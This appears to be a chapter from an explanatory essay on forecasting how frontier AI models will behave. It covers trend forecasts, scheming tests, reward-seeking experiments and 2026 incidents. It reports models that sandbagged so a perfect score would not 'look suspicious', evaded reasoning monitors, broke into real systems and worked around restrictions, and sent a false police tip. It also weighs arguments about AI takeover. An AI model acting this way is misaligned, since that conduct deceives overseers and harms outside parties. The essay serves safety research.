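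In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. Recent coding agents that edit their own code rely on tests instead, favouring versions that score well on programming benchmarks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues find in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. A designer that chooses successors by their scores may therefore pick one whose own successors improve little.

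Defenders of proof reply that statistical evidence is too weak for a long chain of successors. If a successor passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its designer can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000, which still allows almost 300 failures in a million decisions. For a 99 percent chance that none of a billion self-modifications goes wrong, each can have at most about a one in 100 billion chance of failing, and no feasible number of tests could establish a rate that low.

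Even those figures assume that the successor will face the kinds of situation that were tested. The medical AI's records contained little about patients on a second drug, and KataGo's millions of games had not prepared it for rings. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which an evolutionary program, set to design an oscillator, produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed its test, but presumably would have failed in a room without computers. A designer who knows what can change may be able to test for it. But when the successor is more capable than the designer, the designer may not think of the relevant situations, and may be unable to tell whether the successor handled them well.

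A track record is more useful where results are easy to judge, as in chess, whereas a bad decision by an artificial general might not show for years. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) identifies a limit on how far a system can change before its learning becomes unreliable. A modification may improve the system's immediate performance but let it fit patterns so complicated that success on past data no longer indicates success on new data. The paper proposes accepting only modifications that keep the system's capacity to fit such patterns within a bound.

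Proof has a similar weakness, because it applies to a mathematical description of the successor and its surroundings. A proof that the plant's pressure will stay below the limit may assume that the gauges are accurate, and a proof about the oscillator's intended circuit would have left out the radio. Designers can support such assumptions only with tests and experience, so a proof reduces the testing they need but doesn't eliminate it.

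## Forecasting what frontier AI models will do

Companies release AI models without a proof of how they will behave, so developers and governments rely on forecasts. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, now solve mathematics and programming problems that most of their forecasters cannot. Since forecasters are unlikely to predict a model's choices by working out the best one themselves, they extend past trends, look for early signs in simpler tests, train other programs to predict the model, or study how it was trained.

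### Extending the trend

A trend forecast predicts how well future models will do at a task without predicting how they will do it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The method they chose has two steps. It fits a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date, using Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. It then fits an S-shaped curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score:

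rating = a × date + b  score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c × rating + d)))

They tested each method on past data by sorting 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted the method to the first group and predicted the scores of the best models in the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The typical error of the two-step method was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Replacing the ratings with a summary of several benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2 points, but those scores weren't available for every frontier model. Some of the prediction periods lasted only two months, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

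In February 2025, researchers forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, of 54 percent for agents with simple tools and instructions and 87 percent for agents that developers had carefully optimised. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores reported by the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier.

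| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey forecast | Best score by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where human experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

We can't tell from these results whether the 54 percent forecast was right, because they come from optimised agents. Optimisation can make a large difference. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple tools and 62 percent with the best ones. The RE-Bench comparison is also uneven, because that forecast used lightly optimised agents and the final score covers only five of the seven tasks.

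Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but models did so about a year earlier. The result fell within their 95 percent interval of August 2025 to May 2033, but an interval of almost eight years is not much help for planning a year ahead. They had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because most of their data predated models trained to reason at length before answering.

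Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He was more optimistic than most. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

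Todd gives two reasons for his error. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forgot that scores follow a curve, where going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20.

Remembering that scores follow an S-shaped curve would not have been enough to produce a good forecast, because a forecaster could have defended two very different figures for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026. The best score at the end of 2024 was 2 percent before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24 percent afterwards. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7 percent. If *p* is the score, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line, so a forecaster can assume that this value rises by the same amount each year. Starting from 24 percent, the value rose by 0.78 during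 2025, and the same rise in 2026 gives a score of 60 percent. Starting from 2 percent, it rose by 3.5, and the same rise gives 96 percent.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described a rapid path to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

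All of these are outcome predictions, like the forecast that Stockfish will beat Carlsen. A government can use them to estimate when a model will be able to break into a computer network, but not to predict whether the model will try to do so.

### Early warnings from simpler tests

Some developers' safety policies depend on simple tests that are supposed to give warning before a model acquires a dangerous ability. In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, built such tests for scheming, in which a model deceives or undermines its developers or users to pursue its own goal. Some of the tests required the model to reason about itself, and others to keep track of what somebody else knew. In one, the model had to order supplies for the user's gender-reveal party without letting the user learn the baby's sex early from a doctor's email.

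In December 2024 Apollo Research released tests of scheming, having earlier tested models for precursors to it. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of tests, using 22 models that each took every test 100 times. A model's score on the precursor tests was a poor guide to its score on the later ones. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful for prediction, but the hard versions were useless or misleading. Even very capable models often scored zero on the hard versions, because each required a single unusual insight.

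General ability correlated at 0.82 with scores on the early tests but only 0.41 with scores on the scheming tests. Squaring these correlations, differences in general ability account for about 67 percent of the variation in the early test scores and 17 percent in the scheming scores. Apollo suggests that the second correlation is lower because the scheming tests measure what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do. A test of reasoning about other people's knowledge can't show whether a model will use that ability to deceive them.

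Apollo Research recommends testing directly for the behaviour of concern where possible, but cautions that its analysis was small and informal and that other early tests might work better. However, direct tests can't give a warning until some model already shows the behaviour.

### Programs trained to predict another model

A forecaster can also learn from one model's record, as Maia learned from human chess games. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained programs to predict two small reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. Each program received a question with the target model's written reasoning and answer. One version predicted how likely the target was to give the same answer if run again. Another predicted how much the answer would change if part of the question were removed. For training data, the researchers ran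 the target ten times on every question and every shortened version of it.

They compared the programs with two much larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning without any training on the target. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means that the forecasts put every case in the right order and 0 means that they are no better than chance. These are the results for Qwen3.5-2B:

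| Forecaster | Same answer again | Effect of removing text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The trained programs used less than a ten-thousandth as much computation as the larger models. Experience with the target was therefore more useful than greater general ability, as it was when Stockfish was used to predict weak chess players. A model's written reasoning often omits things that affected its answer, so it can mislead a reader who trusts it. But a program trained on thousands of examples can learn which patterns in the text go with an unstable answer, even if the text is inaccurate.

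Each program began as a copy of its target and then learned the forecasting task. For OLMo, a program that started with random weights did worse, scoring 0.48 instead of 0.57 on repeated answers and 0.53 instead of 0.72 on removed text. A copy already represents the target's way of writing, so it needs to learn only how those representations relate to later behaviour. Levy and colleagues didn't try starting from a different trained model, so their results show that a trained starting point helps but not that it has to be the target. When OLMo simply read its own reasoning, it predicted itself less well than GPT-5.4 and Claude did, so being the same model was not enough for the best predictions.

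The programs were much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. When the researchers trained one on two sets of questions and tested it on a third set, of logic puzzles, its correlation for repeated answers was 0.005. Brief extra training on the new set raised it to 0.44. Bellot and colleagues proved that the medical AI's old records didn't determine its choices in a new setting, and this is a practical version of the same problem. Extra training solves it only if somebody can first run the target in the new setting.

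### Predicting a model from its training data

Researchers can also forecast a model's behaviour before the model exists. Training a model on examples of one narrow fault, such as insecure computer code, sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether anyone could predict these effects from the training data. They wrote over 5,000 questions, each asking whether training one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets would make one of 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery or deception, clearly more common.

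Frontier models did little better than chance when asked directly, and models asked to forecast the effects of their own training did worse than chance. Chen and colleagues had more success by splitting up the problem. They had a language model read the training data and give two ratings, one for how strongly the data encouraged a particular failure and one for how strongly it encouraged bad behaviour in general. A simple formula combined these ratings with how often the failure had followed training in other cases and how often the model being trained already showed it.

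Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with data left out of the fitting. Given one case where the failure emerged and one where it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 80 percent of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.172 (0.22 × 0.78) for always forecasting 22 percent, roughly the share of cases where the failure emerged. The improvement is modest, and they measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

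### Which behaviours spread

Developers now use reinforcement learning for much of a model's training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing a model as a collection of computations that gain or lose influence over its actions through this kind of selection.

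A forecaster can predict a model's behaviour without matching its reasoning. A doctor can predict that heavy use of an antibiotic will make resistant bacteria more common without knowing how the resistance works. Similarly, a forecaster needs to know how often a model shows some behaviour and whether attempts that include it earn more reward. They can measure both by running the model and its grader, even if nobody could have invented the behaviour or can explain why it succeeds.

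*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait is associated with reproductive success. In its simplest experiment, the grader ignored a trait, but the trait still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no available action had the trait, training could not produce it.

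The developers behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a similar method on 318 training runs. They found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its behaviour afterwards, although some behaviours became far more or less common. Their forecasts improved when they also took into account how much reward each behaviour earned. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share *p* of attempts, and those attempts earn *g* more reward on average than the others. If *k* is a constant for the speed of training, the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rise with each batch of attempts by about

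2 × k × g × p × (1 − p)

A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first, because the model seldom tries it and so is seldom rewarded for it. Suppose that 2*kg* is 0.1 and the behaviour starts at 1 percent. After 500 batches it has reached only 2 percent, and a developer who tested the model then might think it unimportant. It reaches 10 percent after about 950 batches and 50 percent only 130 batches later. A forecaster could foresee this rise by measuring the behaviour's reward, but not by extending a straight line from the first 500 batches.

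Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026). It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. A trick that works on only one kind of puzzle has fewer chances to earn reward as the puzzles become more varied, but working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them.

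Forecasters using this method can measure only the behaviours they have thought of. This matters most for very capable models, which may do something the forecasters didn't anticipate. The forecasters also learn only how common a behaviour will be during training, which may differ from how common it is elsewhere.

### Models that try to please the grader

A model that pursues its developers' intentions and a model that pursues a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a programming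 task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training:

| Promises broken (%) | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40 | 87 |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24 | 9 |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average effect of such beliefs from 33 to 86 points. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning and models learn more about how developers train them.

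A forecaster who knows what a reward-seeking model expects the grader to reward can predict whether it will keep or break the promise, just as Dennett predicted a chess computer's moves from its goal. The forecast is much less certain when there is no grader, or when the model is better than the forecaster at finding ways to raise its score.

It isn't clear how general the result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. As a student project on a different model, it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that released models receive.

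### When a model recognises a test

Every method that relies on tests assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, weakens that assumption. Højmark and colleagues found models that chose what users wanted because they thought the test's graders would reward it. They also cite a case from the system card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The model had obtained answers it was not supposed to see, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

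Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the tasks it doesn't classify as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its developers will see it misbehave in 1 percent of them (0.2 × 5 percent). If the next version recognises 95 percent, they will see it misbehave in 0.25 percent. The new model will appear four times as safe, although its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed.

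In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, the model also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The improvement in its behaviour may be genuine, or the model may have become better at recognising tests. Distinguishing between these explanations would require other evidence, such as records of the model in ordinary use or measurements of what happens inside it.

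### Models that acted outside their tests

Between July and October 2026, several developers disclosed that models being tested had acted on other people's real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites. In most of these, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

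Forecasters had foreseen some of this. They expected models to get better at breaking into computers, although both forecasts for Cybench were too low. Researchers had also warned for years that models trained to score well might cheat. Omohundro's prediction that capable systems would seek resources and survival fits less well, because these models seem to have been trying to finish the tasks they were given. Tests for scheming were not designed to catch this. In its September assessment of the four cybersecurity cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

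The trend forecasts and scheming tests didn't indicate which systems the models would enter or when. They also didn't address the models' mistake of discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, which may have made them act more recklessly. This reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. A forecaster therefore has to predict what a model will believe about its situation as well as what it will do given that belief.

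OpenAI treated the Hugging Face incident largely as a failure of security and supervision. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #178* that the main problem was the models' determination to complete tasks by methods their users would not want. If OpenAI is right, stronger barriers should prevent most such incidents, but if Mowshowitz is right, models will keep looking for ways round the barriers and will find more of them as they improve. Anthropic, by contrast with OpenAI, judged the behaviour in its four cybersecurity cases to be misaligned. After the October cases it also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

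Anthropic also investigated the cause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating because they were faulty or impossible. This version also hacked in a simulation of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face incident. On requests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such things if the researchers said they would grade the task and made the grader visible. This supports forecasts based on training, since the training tasks predicted where the bad behaviour would appear. A forecaster who tested only ordinary requests would have concluded the model was safe.

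### From reward-seeking to takeover

Based on this evidence, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that pursues high scores could have a reason to take control of whatever determines them.

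The o3 experiment and the Hugging Face incident support the first part of this argument, but the later parts have less evidence. A takeover would also require that reward-seeking survive safety training, that a model conclude it would score higher by seizing control than by cooperating, and that people be unable to stop it. Trends in benchmark scores give some evidence about whether people could stop a takeover, but no past case shows how often the other two conditions hold.

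Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make these models possible, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control. Vinge's principle gives one reason to share his doubt, because people would have to guard against plans they can't think of. But they may not need to foresee every plan if they can limit what the system can reach.

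The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such fears are overdone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations will not give an AI system important powers until it has proved reliable in less important work, and that a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at that stage. This trust is based on a track record, so nobody has to predict the system's individual choices.

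Their argument assumes that the system will behave in important work as it did in less important work, and that people will notice when it fails. The events of 2026 put both assumptions in doubt. The system may not behave the same way if it can tell which tasks are tests. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.
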